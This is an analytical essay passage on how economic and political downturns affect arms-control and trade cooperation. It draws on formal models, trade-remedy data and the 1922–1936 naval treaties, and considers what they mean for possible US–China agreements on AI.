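So far, each state has assumed that the other is keeping the agreement, which is harder to believe when relations are bad. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. They respond by arming, and everyone may end up worse off. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how this problem arises even between states that have no wish to attack.

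Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate and would lose little if it turned out to be wrong. To put this in numbers, let q be the chance that the rival is already cheating and L the loss to a state that keeps the agreement while its rival cheats. In the first example, keeping the agreement was better than breaking it by 12 − 10 = 2. A suspicious state keeps it only if

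(1 − q) × 2 ≥ q × L

If L rises from 4 to 10 while G, v and δ stay the same, the chance of rival cheating that the state can tolerate falls from one in three to one in six. Once the state thinks the chance is higher than that, it will cheat, even though it, and perhaps its rival, would have preferred the agreement to last.

Jervis also argues that when weapons favour defence over attack, a state loses less by wrongly trusting its rival, so L is small. When states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they can protect themselves without alarming each other, which should keep q low. Advanced AI seems to make that distinction harder because its chips have both military and civilian uses. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer may differ between, say, cyberattacks and missile defence.

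*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) describes how an arms spiral can develop without suspicion, even between states that understand each other perfectly. A state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it loses less by going to war. The rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. A downturn could plausibly worsen the spiral, since the same army takes a larger share of a smaller income.

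### How much inspectors may see

Inspection can reduce suspicion, but it can also expose military secrets. If inspectors could see everything and respond immediately, G would be close to zero. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) works out when the danger of exposing secrets rules inspection out.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitoring state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. Let S be the surplus, meaning what both states together gain from the deal compared with what they would get if it collapsed. The most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance is S. The deal deters secret arming only if

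δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλD − k

where k is the cost of the programme and D is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater also loses the reward if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon. The right side is what it can expect to gain from trying.

With δ = 0.98, λ = 0.1, S = 4, D = 20 and k = 0.2, the monitoring state needs at least a 39 percent chance of detecting the programme in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. If the weapon becomes more valuable, so that D is 24, the minimum rises to 50 percent.

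There is also a maximum level of inspection, called the *security requirement*. Above it, inspectors would learn so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the maximum were a 60 percent chance of detection, the two states in the example could agree on any level between 39 and 60 percent. But suppose relations worsen, the minimum rises to 50 percent, and the inspected state's secrets become so useful to its rival that the maximum falls to 45 percent. No level of inspection would then meet both limits. The model has no separate variable for hostility, but a political downturn could well change both limits in this way.

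Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring posed no danger to security, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Even if one state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other could only respond slowly, perfect monitoring would leave the slower state no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example of hostility making inspection intolerable. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden so much before, including most of its biological programme, that American intelligence could not be confident of detecting a revival from outside the country. Inspectors therefore wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the programmes.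 But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to these sensitive sites. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, but it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not endangered the regime. That is a strong claim, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had disarmed. There is a better case for the narrower conclusion that American hostility gave Iraq a reason to block the inspections that could have cleared it.

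A state may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. In 1932, during the Great Depression, the British Admiralty opposed inspections of air and land forces partly because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany in the Treaty of Locarno, and French inspectors might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless. A downturn could make this problem worse, because a government that has cut its defence budget has more gaps to hide.

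Better inspection methods can widen the range again. When Washington and Moscow first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. Later talks produced a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were protecting their reputations more than military secrets. Both governments then accepted inspections that would catch enough violations, though not all of them.

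Catching a violation is useless if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If a cheater thinks there is an even chance that the other side will ignore the violation, the expected loss in the first example falls from 12 to 6, which makes cheating worthwhile. This problem may be worse when relations are good, since a government then has a friendship to protect. Trump's suggestion that Lutnick might have held back over Megaspeed is consistent with this. A government that already regards its rival as an enemy has less reason to overlook a violation.

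### Why a long future can delay agreement

Governments that care a lot about the future are better at keeping agreements but may be slower to make them. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then face the temptation to cheat. Each prefers a different deal and waits for the other to give in. The longer a state expects to benefit from its preferred deal, the more reason it has to wait.

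Once they have a deal, it lasts only if, for each state,

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

Here r is the discount rate, which is high when δ is low, and Δ is how long it takes the other side to detect cheating and respond. A state gets z a year from the deal, a while it cheats undetected, and −c while there is no cooperation. If neither state gives in at once, the expected wait before they reach a deal is

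(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are one state's yearly benefits from its preferred deal and from the other deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of having no agreement.

In the table's example, the deals divide a yearly benefit of 1 into shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and a cheater gets 2 a year. Both states have the same cost of non-cooperation.

| Discount rate | Yearly cost of non-cooperation | Longest detection time the deal can survive | Expected wait for a deal |
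|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 8.9 years | 27 months |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 years | 13 months |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| 20% | 1.0 | 3.1 years | 4 months |

When the discount rate rises from 5 to 20 percent, the states reach a deal much sooner, but it survives only if they can detect cheating within about two years. A crisis that shortens governments' time horizons could therefore produce quick agreements that do not last. Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable. Past agreements are therefore a biased sample, made up mostly of deals that looked enforceable when the parties made them.

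### When a crisis helps

Doubling what states lose by not cooperating, as in the last row of the table, means the deal can hold with a longer detection time and shortens the wait. A crisis can help the agreement in this way, because v measures the difference between cooperating and not cooperating, which can rise even when both states are getting poorer. Suppose cooperation brings a state 5 a year and rivalry brings it 2. A crisis reduces the benefit of cooperation to 4, but makes conflict so expensive that rivalry brings nothing. v rises from 3 to 4, and the value of future cooperation rises from 12 to 16.

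A crisis may also make an arms race unaffordable. A government that cannot pay for a secret programme gains little by starting one, so G falls. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output. An agreement that saves part of such spending appeals most to a finance ministry that is short of money. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries. Such upheaval is domestic, however, and need not involve a political downturn between the two states.

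The same crisis can still lead governments to give less weight to the future. If v rises to 4 while δ falls to 0.7, future cooperation is worth 9.3, and the agreement narrowly fails because v would have to reach about 4.3 to sustain it. The outcome also depends on whether the crisis hits both sides. If only one state can no longer afford to race, its rival may prefer to keep racing, or demand better terms for stopping. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from non-cooperation is less willing to accept a deal that favours the other side. An agreement that divided the benefits acceptably before a recession may therefore need renegotiating after it, even if neither government has cheated.

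## Do economic crises in fact reduce cooperation?

In theory, a recession could either break an agreement or strengthen it. Researchers have been able to test this on many crises, since economists counted 239 currency crises, 151 banking crises and 79 government debt crises worldwide from 1970 to 2017. Most of the resulting evidence is about economic downturns, and about trade and international organisations rather than weapons.

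### Organisations that outlive crises

Economic crises have hurt some international organisations. After a debt crisis struck Latin America in 1982, the members of the Central American Common Market turned to protectionism and left the organisation nearly idle. But they never dissolved it, and in the early 1990s they gave it more authority and new tasks. In 1997, when a financial crisis spread from Thailand, some observers thought the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would not last much longer. Its members responded to the crisis by setting up a regional scheme for financial cooperation.

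To find out whether such cases are typical, political scientists followed 448 international organisations from 1970 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, and 73 died by this definition. For each year, they added up the currency, banking and debt crises in each organisation's member states and estimated how the total affected its risk of death, allowing for differences in size, design and membership.

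Organisations tended to last longer when their members had more crises. In the model, an organisation has an 86 percent chance of surviving for sixty years if its members have no crises, and a 97 percent chance if they have six or seven a year between them. Each additional crisis therefore lowers the yearly risk of the organisation ending by roughly a fifth. The comparison is extreme, however, because about half of the yearly observations had no crises and only about a tenth had six or more.

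The effect was larger for organisations with an economic mandate, whose chance of survival rose from 70 to 97 percent. For those with a narrow security, social or technical mandate, the researchers could not distinguish any effect from chance. Currency crises were the only type with a clear effect. A collapsing currency makes a country's exports cheaper, which puts pressure on its trading partners' currencies, so neighbours have good reason to work together.

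This is probably because governments value an organisation more when it can help them through a crisis. In the mid-2000s, countries could borrow so cheaply elsewhere that some critics wanted to close the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. After the 2008 crisis, its members greatly increased its funds.

But survival is a weak measure of cooperation, since an organisation that meets only once a decade still counts as surviving. The effect is also weaker if mergers and replacements count as deaths. *The Short and Long(er) of It* (Haftel, Wajner and Eran, 2020) examines the authority and structure of regional economic organisations, and finds that crises set these organisations back at first but strengthen them later. This fits the Central American case, in which recovery took about a decade.

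### Trade barriers when trouble is shared

Governments can cooperate less without leaving an organisation, for example by raising trade barriers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow extra duties, which economists call *trade remedies*, on imports that are unfairly cheap or subsidised, or that suddenly surge and injure a domestic industry. A government that could impose these duties but doesn't shows more restraint than the rules require.

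*Cooperation in Hard Times* (Davis and Pelc 2017) examines when 29 governments, counting the European Union as one, opened trade remedy investigations between 1996 and 2011. Davis and Pelc scored each country's economic troubles from 0 to 6, with one point each for a banking crisis, a currency crisis, a stock market crisis, high inflation, default on domestic debt, and default on foreign debt. The United States scored 2 in 2008, and Indonesia scored 6 in 1998. They also calculated an average score for the rest of the world, giving larger economies more weight.

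Their simplest model estimates how crises change the probability that a government will investigate imports of a given product in the following year:

change in probability = 0.022D + 0.965W − 0.403DW

Here D is the crisis score at home and W is the weighted score abroad. The model includes only products that the government investigated at least once during the period. The table applies the formula to a few cases, where 0.08 represents a severe world crisis by the standards of those years.

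| Crisis score at home | Calm abroad (W = 0) | Some crisis abroad (W = 0.04) | Severe crisis abroad (W = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +3.9 points | +7.7 points |
| 1 | +2.2 | +4.4 | +6.7 |
| 2 | +4.4 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| 5 | +11.0 | +6.8 | +2.6 |

A country in a deep crisis becomes much more protectionist, but most of the increase disappears when the rest of the world is also in trouble. In a more detailed version of the model, a typical worsening of conditions abroad reduces the probability of an investigation by 40 percent for a country with a score of 5.

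For a country with a score of 0, trouble abroad has the opposite effect. Davis and Pelc suggest that firms in crisis-hit countries sell their unwanted goods cheaply wherever demand is still strong, and healthy countries respond with duties. This counts against the idea that governments hold back out of sympathy.

By these estimates, trouble abroad reduces protection only when the home score is above about 2.4. In the rows for mild crises, where the score is 1 or 2, a country still becomes more protectionist during a world crisis, though less so than a country with no crisis at home. The evidence for restraint is therefore strongest for countries like Indonesia in 1998, and weaker for the United States in 2008.

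Davis and Pelc found a similar pattern in 43 countries that could legally raise tariffs by more than 15 percent. When the rest of the world was calm, each additional point on the home crisis score multiplied the odds of such an increase by 2.2. When W, the measure of crisis elsewhere, was 0.08, the multiplier was only 1.5. But when they used recessions instead of their crisis score, an isolated recession at home was associated with fewer tariff increases. The evidence that a crisis at home leads to protection therefore depends partly on the measure used, but the restraining effect of a shared crisis appears with both.

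### Why governments might hold back

Bagwell and Staiger's theory implies that protection should rise in a worldwide recession, because governments have less trade to lose. But Davis and Pelc argue that a shared recession can make retaliation a stronger deterrent. Industries in every country are asking for help and can show the injury that trade rules require for a new duty, so one country's duty is more likely to provoke others. Retaliation also does more damage, because exports may be the best way to recover when consumers at home are spending less.

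Governments can respond to each other's duties only if they notice them. WTO members must report their trade remedies, and during the 2008–09 recession the WTO's secretariat published a list of new trade measures. The World Bank and a new watchdog, Global Trade Alert, also monitored them. Such monitoring can make retaliation more likely, and it can also reassure governments that others are holding back. However, Davis and Pelc could not measure its effect because nearly all the countries in their data belonged to the WTO. Their evidence that governments feared retaliation is also indirect, because they infer that fear from what governments did.

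Bown and Crowley studied import surges rather than recessions. Using American data on 49 trading partners, they estimated that an unusually large rise in imports increased the chance of an antidumping duty by about a third, from 0.17 to 0.23 percent. Davis and Pelc cite later research by the same two economists, who found that import restrictions rose during downturns in thirteen emerging economies. Bad times therefore seem to make governments more protectionist in many cases, though a shared crisis can limit the increase.

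### From the 1930s to the pandemic

The Great Depression was also a shared crisis, but governments did not refrain from protectionism. In 1930 the US Congress passed the Smoot–Hawley tariff, after groups that wanted protection for different goods agreed to support each other's demands. America's trading partners resented losing access to its market just as they were falling into recession. Other countries retaliated and formed exclusive trade blocs. The economic historian Douglas Irwin argues that their discrimination against American goods hurt the United States more than the tariff itself did.

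In November 2008, leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, promised to reject protectionism, and later renewed the promise. Only three of the eleven heaviest users of trade remedies increased the share of their imports under temporary barriers in 2009. The mild downturn of 2001 brought more trade-remedy investigations than the far deeper recession of 2008–09, as one would expect if isolated downturns harm trade more than shared ones.

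Politicians had also learned from the 1930s. Pascal Lamy, who led the WTO during the crisis, kept a photograph of Smoot and Hawley in his office as a warning. References in the US Congress to the Smoot-Hawley tariff peaked during the Asian financial crisis and again in 2009, but did not rise in the recession of 2001.

Other economists point out that production now crosses borders, so fewer firms want tariffs, and that free-trade ideas have become more influential. Davis and Pelc reply that neither change explains why isolated crises still lead to protection. Their argument is good for recent crises, but the two changes could still explain much of the difference between 1930 and 2008.

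The pandemic was also a shared crisis, yet in the spring of 2020 dozens of governments restricted exports of masks, ventilators and other medical goods. France and Germany even did so within the European Union's single market. Fear of retaliation seems to have been too weak to stop them, probably because the goods were scarce. Countries wanted foreign markets to stay open in 2009 because they had goods they could not sell, but a government that let its masks go abroad in 2020 might have been unable to replace them if its suppliers closed their borders. An AI chip shortage would be more like the mask shortage than the glut of 2009, and governments might hoard chips for the same reason.

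Governments can also turn to protectionism without an economic downturn. In 2025, when the world economy grew by 3.5 percent, the United States raised its tariffs to levels not seen in a century. Its partners' countermeasures barely changed the average tariff on American exports, according to the IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025). The retaliatory spiral of the 1930s did not recur, but the prospect of retaliation did not stop Washington from raising tariffs. A government has less to fear from raising tariffs if it expects its partners to hold back, so their restraint may have made the increase easier.

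### Leaving an agreement

States seem to leave international organisations more because of political divisions than economic downturns. A study of 493 organisations found only about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main reason for leaving.

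*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) argues that one departure rarely destroys an organisation, because the average member is not essential and the remaining members may band together. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that the organisation later died in one case out of six. The danger is greater when several members leave, because they may take much of the organisation's money and leadership with them. An agreement between only the United States and China would lack the protection of having other members, since either government could end it by leaving.

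A state that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make agreements later. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* measured this using United Nations records of 2,579 treaties among three or more states from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times but withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Because one exit can encourage others, Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. He compared how often the treaty's other members and outside states joined agreements with that state before and after it left.

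Over the next seven years, the other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the leaver because of its exit. Outside states also knew about the exit but did not react in the same way. If leaving simply gave a state a reputation for unreliability, outsiders should also have become more cautious. Schmidt argues that members react more strongly because the leaver has broken a commitment to them and left them to bear the costs.

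When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the remaining parties reacted more strongly than Japan, which was not a party. Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust, and the other parties expressed disappointment. Japan said only that it would be discouraging if the withdrawal made the deal difficult to continue.

After withdrawals from security or economic treaties, members also became less willing to make agreements on other subjects. Schmidt did not find this after withdrawals from human rights or environmental treaties. A government that leaves an AI agreement might therefore find it harder to reach agreements on trade or other subjects. But 7.9 percent is a small loss if the government expects a decisive military lead. The figure also counts all treaties equally, so it could understate the effect of losing one very important agreement.

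States often quarrel before one leaves a treaty, so it is hard to separate the effect of the exit from that of the quarrel. Schmidt's comparison with outside states controls for changes that affect the leaver's relations with everyone, but it may not control for a dispute already growing among the treaty's members.

### The uneven shock of 2026

As of late 2026, a serious shock has hit the world economy, but not all countries equally. War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, while investment in AI is supporting the countries that buy or make the equipment. In its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF expects global growth of 3.1 percent this year, down from 3.5 percent in 2025. It lowered its forecasts for about 47 percent of economies, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast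 to 3.1 pct* (2026).

Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar face contractions of more than 10 percent, and the IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3 percent. The United States should grow by 2.3 percent and China by 4.5 percent. Thirty-two countries now account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in the April forecast, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

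Neither of the two leading AI powers is in an economic downturn. Davis and Pelc's results are a warning about the countries that are, because governments showed the least restraint when they were in a deep crisis and the rest of the world was not. Oil shortages could add to the problem by giving exporters a reason to keep supplies at home, as shortages of medical goods did in 2020.

A fall in AI investment would spread losses differently. A sell-off of AI-related shares lowered South Korea's main stock index by 5.5 percent on the day the IMF published its forecast. A deeper slump would hurt American investors, Asian chipmakers and probably Chinese technology firms at the same time. The present boom gives governments reason to compete for chips, but a glut might make them value open markets.

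### From tariffs to AI limits

The finding that crises help organisations last longer probably does not extend to most AI agreements. It is clearest for economic organisations, and a limit on military AI would not help a government rescue its banks or support its currency. An AI agreement might become more valuable in a crisis caused by AI. IMF officials already list cyberthreats to the financial system among the risks to the economy, and an organisation that helped governments contain an AI-driven attack on their banks could gain support, as the IMF did after 2008.

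An AI agreement may also have less time to recover from a setback. The Central American Common Market could remain nearly inactive for years because its members could restore their trade later. If two states suspended a limit on frontier models for a year during a recession, one might gain a lead that the other would not accept as the starting point for a new agreement.

Fear of retaliation is more likely to carry over from tariffs to export controls than to secret AI development. Governments publish their tariffs and export rules, so other governments can see them and respond. They might not notice a dangerous model being trained in secret until it was too late to retaliate. Even when a breach is public, the threat of retaliation is weaker if the government breaking the agreement expects to be far ahead by the time others respond.

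The study of 448 organisations does suggest that an organisation's design affects how long it lasts. Those with more independent bodies and procedures, such as a secretariat and formal means of monitoring, settling disputes and enforcing decisions, tended to last longer, and the difference was about as large as the effect of crises. Part of the reason may be that states create these only for agreements they already value. In a political downturn, a secretariat could keep technical staff and inspection procedures in place while the United States and China were not speaking.

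## What happened to the naval treaties in the Great Depression?

The battleship was the leading military technology of its day, and from 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan had an agreement that limited how many each could own. While it was in force, the Wall Street crash of 1929 began an economic downturn, followed by a political one in September 1931, when Japanese troops started to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

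The order of events doesn't fit very well with the idea that the Depression caused the naval agreement to break down. An earlier recession had helped bring the agreement about, and in the early years of the Depression the United States built fewer warships than the limits allowed.

### Why three navies stopped building battleships

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during it, and Britain felt it had to match them. All three were short of money. According to *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), the navy was the largest single item in the American budget and took the largest part of Japan's. Fanning thinks the United States could have afforded a naval race, but that Japan could not, nor could Britain after the expense of the war. American voters had just been through a sharp recession and wanted lower taxes.

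Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. When he heard of Washington's invitation to a conference, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet", as Costlow (2022) recounts in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. Giving up the ships was a small sacrifice because Japan could not pay for them anyway.

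At the conference, which opened in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Britain gave up its old superiority, but it might have fallen to third place if the arms race had continued. Japan had more reason to object, because its navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of the American navy's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) explains that the American navy had reached a similar estimate and therefore wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent.

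The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At 70 percent of the American tonnage, Japan would have had 367,500. The two navies were arguing about the difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty permitted, but both believed it could decide a war.

American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way because they were reading its telegrams. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a secret codebreaking office in New York that posed as a commercial code company, and he had solved the Japanese delegation's cipher. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) rates the results as of "mixed importance", since some translations only repeated what was already in the newspapers. But others revealed the arguments inside the Japanese government and helped the Americans press Japan to accept its minimum position.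 Yardley lost his job when the government closed his office in 1929, then published the story in a book that sold well abroad and probably made the ratio less popular in Japan.

Katō overruled his own officers and accepted 60 percent to protect Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. In return, he obtained a freeze on Pacific bases, which barred the United States from building new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, though not in Hawaii. Similar limits applied to Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands. An American fleet would have had to fight far from any first-class base, so Japan's position was stronger than the 60 percent ratio suggested.

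France and Italy also signed, limited to 175,000 tons each. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives detailed rules for making old ships useless, down to removing range-finders and side armour. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how big the ship would be. The treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties. Perhaps nobody thought inspectors necessary, since a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard. Any party could end the treaty on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice.

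### The cruiser treaty of 1930

The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser, a type of warship smaller and faster than a battleship, but not the number, so the naval powers competed by building more of them. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to agree on a limit at Geneva in 1927 but failed, two years before the Wall Street crash.

The powers tried again in London early in 1930, a few months after the crash, and signed a treaty in April. President Hoover wanted a balanced budget, and American business groups hoped for further tax cuts. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government in Britain settled for fewer than the seventy cruisers its Conservative critics thought necessary. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, warned that without a treaty there would probably be another cruiser race. The powers also agreed to build no replacement battleships until the end of 1936, which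 postponed some of the largest bills. The table gives the main limits, with the cruiser figures from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

| Type of ship, year of treaty | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
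| Light cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |

Japan did better than the heavy-cruiser figure suggests, because the Americans still had many of their heavy cruisers to build. Until they built them, Japan would in practice have about 70 percent of American heavy-cruiser strength. Fanning judges that Japan gained the most from the conference, relative to what each government had wanted beforehand.

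Japan's naval staff was furious all the same. Its chief, Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation of the minister who had accepted the 1922 ratio), said the treaty amounted to "offering us the crumbs and telling us to eat them". When the navy minister returned from London, a junior officer handed him a dagger and called him a traitor. Most newspapers accepted the treaty, and the public generally sided with the government.

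The quarrel was partly constitutional, because the Japanese constitution did not make clear whether the cabinet, or the emperor on the navy's advice, could limit the size of the navy. Hamaguchi avoided claiming the right for his cabinet and argued for the treaty before the emperor's Privy Council, which approved it unanimously after weeks of sharp debate. Katō Kanji had resigned in June, before the council received the treaty. Several senior officers who had supported the treaty also lost their posts. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following August.

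By then the Depression had begun, but the dispute over the limits was much older. Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* to show that opposition to them had grown among officers throughout the 1920s, especially on the naval staff.

### What the slump did at first

The Depression at first strengthened support for naval limits. American output fell by about a third, and few politicians wanted to spend money on warships. Hoover's government announced that it would build only five of the eleven destroyers Congress had funded. When Carl Vinson, who chaired the House naval committee, proposed a larger programme, the House voted it down. Peace groups found it easier to argue for further cuts.

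But the Americans were falling behind. Between 1922 and early 1933 they began or funded 74 warships, while Japan began or funded 188. BNY Labor History's *The New Deal Yard, 1933-1937, Part 2*, a history of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, puts Japan's fleet at 95 percent of its treaty allowance in 1932 and America's at 65 percent. If Japan's allowance was 60 percent of America's, its fleet was about 88 percent as large (0.60 × 0.95 ÷ 0.65), though this calculation is rough because the allowances differed between types of ship. As long as the Americans didn't build, Japan had a better ratio than its admirals had asked for in 1921.

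The slump did more political damage in Japan. Exports fell steeply, especially sales of raw silk to the United States. The Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 shut out many other Japanese goods, and naval officers resented it as an act of economic warfare. The officers also began to doubt the strength of the Western economies, and therefore how much Japan gained from cooperating with them.

In September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria used Chinese boycotts and an alleged plot to blow up a Japanese-run railway as pretexts for seizing the province. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this and could not stop it. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and his death marked the end of party government in Japan. The London treaty came up repeatedly at their trial in 1933. The American attaché reported that the publicity served as a warning of more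 "direct action" unless the government dealt with the "economic and social evils of the capitalistic democracy". This is probably the best evidence that hardship and hostility to the treaty had become connected in Japanese politics.

### The world disarmament conference

A much larger negotiation failed in the same years. About sixty governments met at Geneva in February 1932, under the League of Nations, to limit armies and air forces as well as navies. The peace treaty of 1919 had disarmed Germany and described this as the first step towards general limits, so Germany now demanded equal treatment. France would not reduce its army without a promise of British or American help if Germany attacked, and neither country would give one. Hoover proposed cutting armaments by about a third, which would have saved governments money during the Depression, but his proposal did not include the promise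 France wanted.

Hitler took power in January 1933 and withdrew Germany from the conference and the League that October. The talks petered out in 1934. Nearly every government at Geneva needed to save money, but they could not agree because the French feared a German attack more than a deficit. The Depression contributed indirectly to this failure by helping Hitler to power. But France had already refused to sign the main limits in London in 1930 because it lacked the same security guarantee.

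### Warships as public works

A limit on warships saves money, which helps when a government is trying to cut spending, but the limit can look like a drawback once the government is trying to create jobs.

Vinson made this argument to Hoover's successor, Franklin Roosevelt, with more success. U.S. Congress' *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery* (1933), which created Roosevelt's public works programme, listed naval vessels alongside highways, slum clearance and flood control. On the day he signed it, June 16, 1933, Roosevelt also issued *Executive Order 6174* (1933), which allotted the navy up to $238 million, about 7 percent of the $3.3 billion public works fund. The money paid for 32 ships: two aircraft carriers, four cruisers, twenty destroyers, four submarines and two gunboats.

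Claude Swanson, the navy secretary, said that 85 percent of the money would go to labour and that every state would benefit. Trade unions had been unsure. At the American Federation of Labor's convention in 1932, machinists who depended on naval contracts asked for a resolution in favour of a big navy, but the delegates dismissed it. The federation's leaders soon changed their minds. Its president, William Green, said that anti-war policies that "wipe out men's jobs" without providing for their future were not the way to peace.

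The programme was slow to provide emergency relief. According to BNY Labor History, the Brooklyn yard needed almost two years to design ships, order materials and begin hiring many workers. Its workforce nearly doubled between 1934 and 1936. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits, which meant about a hundred more ships.

None of this broke the treaties. The 1933 law allowed only ships that the London treaty permitted, and it let the president stop building if the powers agreed on further limits. But stopping would now have put shipyard workers out of work. The programme also made the treaties less attractive to Japan. Once the Americans had built all the ships they were allowed, Japan's fleet would fall from around 88 percent of theirs back towards 60 percent.

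### Japan leaves

Japan was already cheating by then. Its new *Mogami* class of cruisers carried fifteen guns on a hull that was supposed to stay under the 10,000-ton limit. Designers planned for 9,500 tons, but the ships weighed 11,200 at launch and 12,400 after a refit in 1937 and 1938. British intelligence knew about the building programme and estimated the ships at 8,500 tons or more. The British and Americans suspected a violation, but not one of this size. A cruiser's weight is much harder to judge from a distance than the number of cruisers, and the negotiators in London had relied on good will without discussing *verification* (the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement).

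The overweight ships were a modest advantage, and Japan made its main challenge to the treaties openly. When the three powers met in London in late 1934 to prepare for the next conference, Japan asked the other two to replace the ratio with the same upper limit for all. Its ambassador in Washington said Japan would scrap half its navy in exchange, according to Press Association's *Japan to Act*. The United States and Britain refused. Both had commitments in more than one ocean, and with equal fleets Japan would have dominated the western Pacific.

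Japan then asked the other signatories to end the treaty jointly. None agreed, so it gave notice alone on December 29, as Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. In the American reply, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. An American telegram from that month, in the published State Department files, also states that Japan had a legal right to leave the naval treaty, but that it had acted illegally by violating another treaty, which protected China.

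Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. The other powers signed a weaker treaty that mainly required them to tell each other what they were building, and the old limits, including the freeze on Pacific bases, expired at the end of that year. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, had reasoned that Japan could not afford a naval race. The army and navy were already taking about 47 percent of the budget for 1935–36, and the national debt was approaching a full year's national income. He had thought Tokyo would look for a compromise once the Americans built up to their limit and showed they were serious.

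### Was it the Depression?

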